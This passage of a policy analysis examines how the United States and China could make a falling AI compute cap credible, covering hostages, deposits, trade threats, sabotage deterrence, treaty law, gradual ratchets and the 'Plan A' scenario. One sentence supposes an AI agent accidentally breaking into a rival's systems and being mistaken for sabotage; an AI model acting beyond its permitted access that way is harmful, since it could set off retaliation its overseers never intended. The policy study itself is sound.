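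The United States would probably find a research ban harder to impose, because its constitution protects most scientific publication. In 1979 the American government went to court to stop a magazine from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, then dropped the case after another publication released similar information. China could impose a ban more easily, but Americans would be less likely to learn from its press, courts or whistleblowers whether Chinese laboratories were obeying it.

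## What could make promised reductions believable?

A ban on research would be another promise that a government might later regret. Governments can make such promises easier to believe by arranging to lose something valuable if they break them.

The economist Thomas Schelling illustrated the idea in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) with a kidnapper who has lost his nerve and wants to free his victim, but fears that the victim will go to the police. The victim will gladly promise silence, but once free he has no reason to keep his word. Schelling's solution is for the victim to make himself safer by giving the kidnapper material for blackmail. He can confess a damaging secret or, if he has none, do something disgraceful in front of the kidnapper.

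Oliver Williamson applied similar reasoning to business in *Credible Commitments* (1983). A supplier who builds a factory for one customer risks the customer cancelling the order. The customer can reassure the supplier by handing over a "hostage", something it forfeits if it cancels. But the supplier may be tempted to keep the hostage whatever the customer does. Williamson's example is a king who must send one of two equally loved daughters to another court. He should send the less beautiful one, because her captor will be less tempted to keep her. A good hostage is worth a lot to the party that gives it up and little to the party that holds it. By that standard AI chips are poor hostages, since either government could use the other's.

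### What each side could put at risk

Almost all the evidence on how hostages would work under a compute cap comes from other fields. The table shows four ways to apply the idea.

| Arrangement | Who holds the asset | What triggers its loss | How the holder could abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in joint custody | Both governments together | A missed cut or forbidden training run | Either could shut the chips down over an unrelated quarrel |
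| Data centres within the rival's reach | The owner, though the rival could cut them off | The rival's finding that the owner has cheated | The rival could invent a violation to gain an economic advantage |
| Cash deposits | A neutral bank | A missed cut | A government could dispute a completed cut to keep its rival's money frozen |
| Benefits released in steps | The government that provides them | A missed cut stops the next instalment | The provider could withhold payment after the cut, or ask for more |

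Joint custody works only if neither government can use the chips alone. From 1958 to 1963, Britain hosted American Thor nuclear missiles that would launch only if a British and an American officer each turned a key. Engineers could design chips that stop working unless both governments send them a new code every month. A government that seized such chips would gain little until it broke the lock. But Britain and the United States were allies, whereas China would have to worry that Washington would withhold its codes during a crisis over Taiwan.

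In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib propose that the U.S. and Chinese governments jointly back the world's best AI lab. A government that left would lose access to the lab. But its researchers would take home what they had learned, so a government that left after five years would probably lose less than one that left after the first year.

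Chinese companies have already put much of their computing within Washington's reach by renting American chips in other countries. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that these rentals supplied two fifths of China's AI compute before the American rule of November 2026 restricted them. The United States imposed the rule even though China had not broken any promise about training limits. According to GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate*, the administration wanted to calm a public outcry over, among other things, sales of Nvidia chips to firms suspected of smuggling. A government that holds a rival's computing as a hostage can therefore have reasons to act against it that no treaty anticipated.

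Washington can also act quickly. According to ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5 model on a Tuesday in June 2026 and had taken it offline by Friday, after the commerce department sent a private letter restricting foreign access. This kind of hostage would be mutual only if American companies built data centres that China could reach, but Trump says he will not let them build abroad.

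Cash deposits are simpler, but their effect depends on when the money is returned. The next table uses the gains from cheating in the earlier unravelling example, where the prospect of future cooperation restrains neither government, so only the deposit can deter cheating. Suppose each government deposits 6 and gets 2 back after every completed cut.

| Cuts completed | Gain from cheating | Deposit still at stake | Does cheating pay? |
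|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 6 | No |
| 1 | 2.6 | 4 | No |
| 2 | 3.4 | 2 | Yes |
| 3 | 4.4 | 0 | Yes |

The deposit secures only the first two cuts, because the bank returns the money while the gain from cheating grows. If the bank kept all 6, no government would gain by cheating at any of these stages. But the bank would have to hold the deposit for as long as the cap lasted, because a government could exceed its lowered limit the day after getting its money back. The deposit would also have to grow if the gain from cheating did.

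The threat of losing money may also be too weak to make a state keep its promise. Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's foreign reserves in 2022, and Russia went on fighting in Ukraine. The comparison is loose, because Russia had never offered those reserves as a guarantee. Still, a government that expected AI to make it the world's strongest power might well accept a similar loss. The freeze also gave Beijing a good reason not to leave large sums where other governments can take them.

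If benefits are released in steps, the parties have to agree on who moves first. Iran and the United States were stuck on this in October 2026, according to War on the Rocks' *Shows of Strength and Signs of Strain*. Iran wanted access to its assets and relief from sanctions before it would discuss nuclear limits, and Washington was reluctant to grant these without a guarantee of progress on inspections. Iran had reason to want the benefits first, because it had shipped most of its enriched uranium abroad under the 2015 nuclear deal, and the United States left that deal in 2018. Smaller steps would reduce what either side could lose by going first. But if the United States gave China chips as the benefit, each delivery would also make it easier for China to break out of the limit later.

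### Threatening to throttle trade

Trade between the United States and China is worth far more than any deposit they are likely to make. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that China will not agree to slow AI development on terms that leave it permanently in second place, so the United States must be prepared to threaten to severely restrict trade to get a deal that binds both countries. They want this pressure to lead to cooperation. In March 2025, in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, they had already called collaboration the rational American response to China's progress.

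Their claim about second place fits the Chinese reaction to an American proposal in September 2026. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower development at the frontier and tighter chip controls, and wanted democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible", according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. China's foreign ministry dismissed this as fearmongering. Chinese experts quoted by Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, said that Americans on both sides of the debate over slowing down were trying to contain China. The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* gives an economic reason for China to refuse a ceiling, which is that China is adding electricity generation much faster than the United States and would be stopped just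 as that advantage began to matter.

A threat to restrict trade would have to persuade China to sign and then remain frightening for as long as the cap kept falling. Schelling also pointed out that a threat must come with a promise not to carry it out if the other side complies. If China expects the restrictions whether or not it signs, it gains nothing by signing. The November chip rule made that promise harder to believe, because Washington imposed the rule without offering to lift it in return for a limit on training.

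American pressure can hurt China. Mint's *US officials keen to squeeze China's AI dreams should exercise caution* reports that an index of Chinese technology shares fell 13% in the two weeks around the November rule. The United States could go further by stopping exports of chipmaking machines. A think-tank report discussed in ChinaTalk's *The Case for DUV Controls* projects that if those exports stopped now, China could be making only about a hundredth as many AI chips as the United States by the mid-2030s. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, the former White House official Chris McGuire argues that the United States has the advantage in a trade war.

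The trade war of 2025 counts against McGuire's view. GZERO Media describes China's retaliation as massive and effective, and Trump backed down. China can restrict rare earths, which American companies need for missiles and drones, and Kyle Chan told NDTV that the American AI boom relies on many Chinese data-centre components. Washington has also shown that it will relax chip controls for money. *A Strategy of Extraction* (Bauerle Danzman, 2026) describes how the administration let Nvidia and AMD resume selling advanced chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue. A Chinese leader might reasonably expect Washington to drop its next threat for money too.

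Huawei is still so far behind Nvidia that the threat could work for some years. But Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that controls on chips and hardware alone will not stop China from developing advanced AI. If the United States carried out the threat and cut off trade, it would also give up most of its power to punish China again. Michael McFaul, a former American ambassador to Russia, argues in *How To Manage Tech Competition with China* that dependence on trade makes aggression more expensive for China, and that a fully independent China would have less to lose.

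Chinese suspicion of American proposals for limits is already strong. Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times, in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), that Beijing naturally sees any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". At the Geneva talks in 2024, according to people who were there, the Chinese delegates treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and soon turned to export controls. If Washington combined a compute cap with a threat to China's trade, those delegates would feel that their suspicion had been confirmed.

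The Business Times' *The Trump-Xi truce stops at AI; who gets caught in the middle?* goes further and claims that governments can bargain over tariffs and rare earths but not over AI capability, because it decides their relative power. That is too strong, since the superpowers bargained over nuclear missiles, although they were nearly equal when they did. Throttling trade might push China to accept unpleasant terms, such as inspections. It seems unlikely to make China accept permanent inferiority, and Goldstein and Salib themselves do not expect that. China would also want a way to punish the United States for cheating, perhaps by withholding rare earths under the same treaty.

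### Deterrence by sabotage

A government could instead threaten the rival's AI projects directly. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If either state tried to build an AI that would give it a decisive advantage, the other could disable the project through covert sabotage or cyberattacks, with missile strikes as a last resort. A state that expects this has less reason to start such a project.

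Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say they are analysing threats that states can already make, not advocating attacks. To keep those threats stable, they suggest measures such as building large data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, separates two claims that some critics have confused. One is a prediction that China would sabotage an American project rather than be disempowered, and that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The other is a recommendation that both countries develop AI slowly together while each can still disable the other's projects. Showing that China would not dare to attack would undermine the prediction, but governments might still be able to make the threat credible.

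*Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that deterrence could slow both countries down, but raises a more serious difficulty. AI companies may learn to protect their projects from hackers and saboteurs. That would leave only the threat of missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. Remote data centres would reduce deaths from a strike, but not the danger of bombing a nuclear-armed country.

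A treaty might make deterrence work better by giving both sides an agreed line. It is hard to say when an AI project becomes "destabilising", but a training run is either above the cap or below it. Deterrence is still too blunt to enforce small reductions. In the second year of the illustrative case, the cap is 1.1×10^25 FLOP, and nobody would believe that Washington would bomb a data centre over a run of 1.3×10^25 FLOP. A state could exceed the cap slightly each year without ever doing anything worth a war. After four years, the forbidden cluster might also be just 145 chips in an office building.

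Covert sabotage is less dangerous but less decisive. Around 2009 and 2010, the Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed roughly a thousand Iranian centrifuges for enriching uranium, but Iran soon had more than before. A few months' delay might be enough to stop an AI breakout if the rival used the time to catch up. But a government could mistake an accidental break-in by an AI agent for sabotage and retaliate.

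### Laws that bind the next government

Without a legal commitment, a new government can drop its predecessor's policy almost at once. Sullivan urged the incoming Trump team to continue the AI dialogue, but told the Los Angeles Times that the team did not seem very interested. Chip controls changed just as easily. Under Biden, the default was to refuse licences to sell Nvidia's H200 to China. *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft* (Esposito and Sergi, 2026) describes how the commerce department switched to deciding case by case in January 2026.

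Ratifying a treaty would be a stronger signal, because it takes two thirds of the Senate and therefore support from both parties. A later president could still leave, as President George W. Bush left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty without asking the Senate. In 2023 Congress prohibited presidents from leaving NATO unless two thirds of the Senate approved or Congress passed a law allowing it. Congress could do the same for a compute treaty, although no court has decided whether such a prohibition is constitutional.

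Congress could also write the schedule of cuts into American law, so that the limit on American companies would keep falling even if a president left the treaty. To stop the cuts, opponents would need a majority in both houses and the president's signature. Kydland and Prescott proposed in 1977 that changes to economic policy rules take effect only after two years. The same delay before any repeal of the cuts would give China time to prepare, but a later Congress could repeal the delay as well.

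A president can also decline to enforce a law. In 2024 Congress required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app's American business or face a ban. The Supreme Court upheld the law, but Trump repeatedly postponed enforcement during 2025. If a president treated a compute law the same way, the schedule of reductions would remain law, but American companies could exceed its limits.

Some laws could make a bargain with China harder. Esposito and Sergi describe the AI Overwatch Act, a bill that would let Congress block licences for advanced chips within 30 days and would require officials to refuse any chip more powerful than the H200. If it passed, an American president could not promise China better chips after each completed cut.

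Chinese law offers Washington much less reassurance. The National People's Congress rarely refuses what the Communist Party's leaders want, so its approval would be weak evidence that they would keep to the cap, and no Chinese court could force them to. The two governments would therefore probably need to give different guarantees. The United States could offer a law that is hard to repeal, while China would have to put more money or chips at risk. Beijing might well resent this as another sign of second-class status.

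## Is a gradual ratchet easier to agree than one low cap?

A gradual ratchet starts with a limit close to the computing power developers already use and lowers it over many years. One argument for it over an immediate low cap is that a government needs a smaller guarantee from its rival when it risks less at each step. In the illustrative case, a ratchet starting at 10^26 FLOP would restrict only State A on the first day, while an immediate cap of 10^24 FLOP would restrict all three states.

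Most of the theory on this choice comes from formal models of two parties who could each gain by cheating the other. The models were not written with AI in mind, and some fit a compute cap better than others.

### What small first steps can reveal

Small steps help when neither side knows whether the other means to keep its word. *Starting small and renegotiation* (Watson, 1999) models a long partnership with this uncertainty. The partners jointly set the stakes, and each decides over time whether to cooperate or betray the other. Watson studies an outcome in which they start with low stakes and gradually learn about each other.

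An invented example shows why this can work. State A thinks there is a 60% chance that State B will keep its promises. A gains 10 from a full agreement if B complies and loses 20 if B cheats. A would lose 2 on average, so it refuses. Suppose they first try an agreement a tenth of the size, on which A expects to lose 0.2. If a dishonest B would cheat straight away, A finds out while little is at stake and signs the full agreement only if B is honest. Before the trial, A can therefore expect to gain 6 on average from the full agreement, or 5.8 after subtracting the expected loss on the trial.

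The example fails if a dishonest B is patient enough to behave well in the trial and cheat later. A then gains 1 from the trial but loses 2 on the full agreement, so it would have done better to refuse. A trial is informative only if a dishonest government would be tempted to cheat during it. The first reductions in a compute cap might not create that temptation, because a state planning a breakout could comply with them while it added chips and improved its algorithms.

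A companion paper, *Starting Small and Commitment* (1999), reaches a more hopeful result. In the outcomes it describes, partners quickly reveal whether they are trustworthy, and two trustworthy partners can cooperate however pessimistic they were at first. The paper contrasts this quick sorting with Watson's less hopeful result for partners who can renegotiate. Governments can always renegotiate, so that result is probably the better guide.

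Experimental evidence gives some support for starting small. In *Starting Small*, Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2016) had people play a two-round game in which each could gain by betraying the other. Players who could choose how to divide the stakes between the rounds learned to put less at stake in the first, and this helped them more than when the experimenters imposed the same division. This suggests that states should write their own schedule, although people in a laboratory have much less to lose than governments.

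A ratchet also gives the parties time to build institutions. By the time the deep cuts take effect, inspectors know the data centres, and the two governments have settled how to count operations and resolved a few disputes. In 1987 the ozone treaty's members agreed only to halve CFC production, but within five years they had agreed to end it.

### Why gradual cooperation can stop short

Lockwood and Thomas (2002), in *Gradualism and Irreversibility*, study two players who choose a level of cooperation in each period and can never lower it. In their main example, a player at level c₁ whose partner is at level c₂ receives

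c₂ − c₁²/2

If both players are at the same level of cooperation c, each gets c − c²/2 per period, which is largest when c is 1. But they can't jump straight to 1, because a player who stayed at 0 while the other jumped would get 1 per period instead of 0.5. The player who had jumped could not take its cooperation back, and could punish the other only by refusing to cooperate any further. The players therefore always need some further cooperation left to withhold.

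With a discount factor of 0.8, the best path the players can sustain starts at 0.4. Under Lockwood and Thomas's equations, each later level is 0.4 plus the previous level's square divided by 1.6, which gives 0.5, 0.56, 0.59 and 0.62. The players reach only 0.69 by the tenth period, and they approach 0.8 without ever getting there. Near 0.8, a player who goes slightly higher loses about 0.8 per unit. Its partner's matching step in the next period is worth 1 per unit then, or 0.8 now, so above that level the player would lose more than it gained. More patient players get closer to 1 but still stop short of it.

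Lockwood and Thomas give disarmament as an example of cooperation that is hard to reverse, because complex weapons are hard to rebuild once destroyed. A ratchet that destroyed AI chips would be similar, and the parties might stop while both still owned a dangerous number. A training cap that leaves the chips in place is much easier to reverse. In the model, reversibility helps cooperation because a cheated player can also withdraw some of its earlier cooperation. If cooperation is at all reversible, players who are patient enough can go to the best level immediately. The model therefore supports dismantling chips slowly more strongly than it supports lowering a training cap slowly.

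However, some losses under a training cap are permanent. If A stops for three years while B catches up, A does not regain its lead by leaving the agreement. The model also assumes that the players are identical, but the United States and China differ.

Governments have cut tariffs gradually too, although tariffs are easy to restore. One explanation, which Lockwood and Thomas attribute to other economists, is that the first cuts move workers out of protected industries, so governments later gain less by restoring the tariffs. Early cuts in a compute cap might have a similar effect if companies moved their chips and staff from training to running existing models. But each cut would be harder than the last if companies kept building for whatever training was still legal.

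### The case for going low at once

Supporters of an immediate low cap have to win one big political fight, which they might do in the weeks after a frightening accident. With a ratchet, they have to win again at every reduction, long after the public has lost interest, against companies that have arranged their business around the present limit. Under a low cap, by contrast, nobody has a reason to build a data centre for next year's permitted training run.

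Someone might also train a dangerous model before the later cuts take effect. Scher and colleagues recommend a low threshold because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and setting the limit too high could do enormous harm. Waiting is also risky because AI chips might spread to more places and AI systems might start to speed up AI research. Scher and colleagues cite experts whose median estimates of when AI research will be automated range from 2028 to 2033.

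Suppose the cap starts at 10^26 FLOP at the beginning of 2027 and efficiency triples every year. If the parties divide the cap by three each year, the best permitted models never get weaker, so if a 10^26 run is already dangerous, the danger remains. If they divide it by six, the strength of the best permitted run, measured in early-2027 compute, halves each year. It then takes about 6.6 years, until the second half of 2033, for the best permitted run to be as weak as a 10^24 run was at the start. Most of those experts' dates would have passed by then.

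This seems to me the strongest argument against a slow ratchet, but it persuades only a government that already takes the danger seriously.

The others would see mainly the losses. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan would give up useful AI and the American lead, risk leaking secrets during inspections, and hurt industry and financial markets. Those losses would all come at once, so every owner of AI chips would fight the cap at the same time.

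A low cap also needs inspectors who can find small clusters from the first day. The staged version that Scher and colleagues outline therefore introduces monitoring gradually and tests verification before the ban imposes the whole limit at once. This keeps some of the ratchet's advantages, because the parties can learn about each other while they prepare, but large training runs stay legal until then. The parties would also have to lower the cap again if algorithms kept improving despite the restrictions on research.

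### The longer the deal, the harder the bargaining

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, shows that caring about the future makes an agreement easier to enforce but harder to reach. A patient government is less likely to cheat because it has more future cooperation to lose. It is also more willing to hold out for better terms because it will live with them for a long time.

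In Fearon's model, two states can choose between two deals. The first is worth x a year to state 1 and 1 − x to state 2, and the second is worth y and 1 − y, where x is larger than y. Each waits for the other to give in, and until one does, they lose c₁ and c₂ a year. Both discount the future at a rate r. If neither gives in immediately, the expected wait is

(x − y) / (r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

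Suppose State A wants equal percentage cuts and State B wants a single ceiling. The state that gets its preferred deal receives a payoff of 0.8 a year and the other receives 0.2, while each loses 0.5 for every year without a deal. If both states have a yearly discount rate of 0.25, the expected wait for a deal is 1.7 years. If they are more patient, with a rate of 0.05, the expected wait is 8.6 years.

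A longer agreement tends to delay settlement, much as greater patience does. Fearon finds that states settle faster, on average, when the benefits of cooperation will last only a short time. This counts against a permanent low cap, because the first terms would also decide permanently who keeps their old models and how inspectors count operations. It also counts against a schedule fixed for years, because negotiators in 2027 would have to fight over the limits for 2035.

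A ratchet made of short agreements avoids some of this. B can accept a poor limit for 2028 more easily if it expects to bargain again for 2029. But a short agreement gives a state less to lose by cheating. And if each year's shares become the starting point for the next, the first deal is permanent in practice, and both sides will bargain over it as such.

Two other parts of the formula favour a low cap. If everyone has the same very low limit, there may be less to divide, so x − y is smaller. And if both governments fear a catastrophe, they lose more by waiting. Raising each side's yearly loss from 0.5 to 5 cuts the 8.6-year wait to about 1.2 years. But in a version of the model where neither state knows how much the other loses from delay, the one that loses less holds out longer and tends to win, so each government would gain by seeming relaxed about the danger.

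Fearon acknowledges that limiting the choice to two deals is restrictive. Real negotiators can split the difference, in which case theory makes no clear prediction, although long standoffs remain possible when each side is unsure how much the other will accept. He also points out that states have little reason to bargain seriously over a deal they think nobody could enforce. They may instead discuss how to make monitoring possible, or sign something vague. Trump's talk of "joint guardrails" in Shenzhen would fit this pattern, though serious negotiations can also start vaguely.

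### Starting with the willing

A treaty can also grow by adding members. *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1998) argues that states can cooperate more deeply if they admit members in sequence, starting with those that prefer the most cooperation. Suppose five states would accept cuts of 90%, 80%, 70%, 30% and 10%. If all five have to agree at the start, they settle on 10%. If the first three begin alone, they can agree on 70% and admit the others once they will accept it. The Paris Agreement, by contrast, took in almost every state at once and let each government choose its own target.

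Downs and colleagues test the idea on the history of the European Union and twenty environmental agreements. Those are reasonable tests for pollution and trade, but with a compute cap, unlike in most of those cases, the most willing states may be the ones with the fewest chips. Countries without large clusters could sign a very strict cap and change almost nothing. If the United States signed without China, it would give up its lead to a rival that was still training AI models.

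The first members therefore have to include both the United States and China, however reluctant they are, and the first deal can go only as far as the less willing of the two will accept. Adding members in stages is more useful for bringing in other states. Scher and colleagues expect nearly all of them to follow a coalition led by the United States and China, although states that joined late would be accepting terms they had not written.

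### Plan A: a ceiling that rises

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published a scenario called *AI 2040: Plan A*. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post on Astral Codex Ten by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains how the plan would work.

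1. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, trace the existing ones and move them into licensed data centres that both can audit.
2. From the early 2030s, companies train stronger models in those data centres under a shared ceiling on capability, which both countries raise at the same rate.
3. In the mid-2030s they pause, at models about as able as the most brilliant people. They keep these models under heavy guard and use them to work out how to make stronger ones safe.
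4. Around 2040, once they are very confident that the systems share human goals, they let development continue to superintelligence.

Plan A would be easier to start than a falling cap, because the early steps give both sides better models. A government that cheated would lose the increases still to come, the kind of punishment Lockwood and Thomas describe. According to Astral Codex Ten, China has an extra reason to agree because it is behind and the plan would enforce a tie.

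Hidden chips would also matter less at first. The AI Futures Project estimates that the governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. That would leave about 300,000 hidden, based on Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million. Koopmanschap and Barten expect perhaps a million to stay untraced. If the 300,000 were all H100s, they could reach a cap of 10^24 FLOP in about an hour. Under a rising ceiling, a secret project would have to overtake lawful models that keep improving. The AI Futures Project calculates that this secret project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

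That estimate is one reason the plan doesn't go more slowly. Alexander also worries that the deal will not last, and notes that the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran barely survived two years. He expects that if the parties spent fifty years doing nothing, the AI deal would collapse and the race would resume.

Plan A's scenario assumes that the United States makes only good decisions, while other countries behave realistically, so it is not evidence that Washington would give up its lead. A shared ceiling would not keep the United States and China equal either. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, the ratio of American to Chinese output would be about nine times higher after ten years. Plan A therefore confines AI-driven growth to monitored economic zones, which would need a further agreement at least as ambitious as the first. A ceiling on capability is also hard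 to apply before a model is trained, which is why Scher and colleagues chose to limit compute.

The pause would be the hardest promise to keep, because Plan A puts off the commitment problem until the reward for cheating is largest. By the mid-2030s, both countries would have far more chips and much better models than they do now, and each would have to stop just short of building a system that might give it lasting control.

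Readers raised other objections under the AI Futures Project's announcement. One argued that because the plan lets researchers keep publishing, somebody could discover an algorithm efficient enough to make a superhuman AI on modest hardware. This reader wanted to make spreading such knowledge a crime. Another called the criticism overstated, because Plan A does try hard to slow algorithmic progress. A third asked how the deal would survive if the US and China shared a secret, very efficient algorithm that each could run without the other knowing. The first reader replied that delay was valuable in itself, which is true but doesn't settle whether the deal would hold.

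A contributor to the project preferred either "Plan S", a halt of more than 25 years, or a variant, "Plan A*", which would tightly restrict the supply of computing power but let algorithms improve. The contributor thinks Plan A* could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. Of these plans, it is the closest to a compute cap, and inspectors can count chips more easily than they can track new algorithms. But its limits would restrain AI less as algorithms improved, unless the parties kept tightening them. One of the scenario's authors said Plan S was a serious proposal and might even be better than Plan A.

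### The three approaches compared

A ratchet is probably the easiest of the three to sign if the first cut is small, but it leaves the hardest cuts to later governments. A low cap requires nearly all the cuts at the start, so leaders would probably have to be frightened already to accept it. Plan A offers both countries more in its early years and then requires them to stop.

| | Gradual ratchet | Immediate low cap | Plan A |
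|---|---|---|---|
| First-day cost | Small if the cap starts near current runs | Very large, especially for the leader | Moderate: training continues, but both governments open their data centres and chip supply |
| Later decisions | One for every cut, or fewer if cuts are automatic | Few while research restrictions hold, more if algorithms improve | Many: each rise in the ceiling, the pause and the restart |
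| Dependence on verification | Lower at first, then greater with each cut | Very high from the first day | High from the first day, and highest during the pause |
| Exposure to exit | Recurs before every cut | Greatest early on, when the losses are new, and after any change of government | Lower while the ceiling rises, greatest at the pause |
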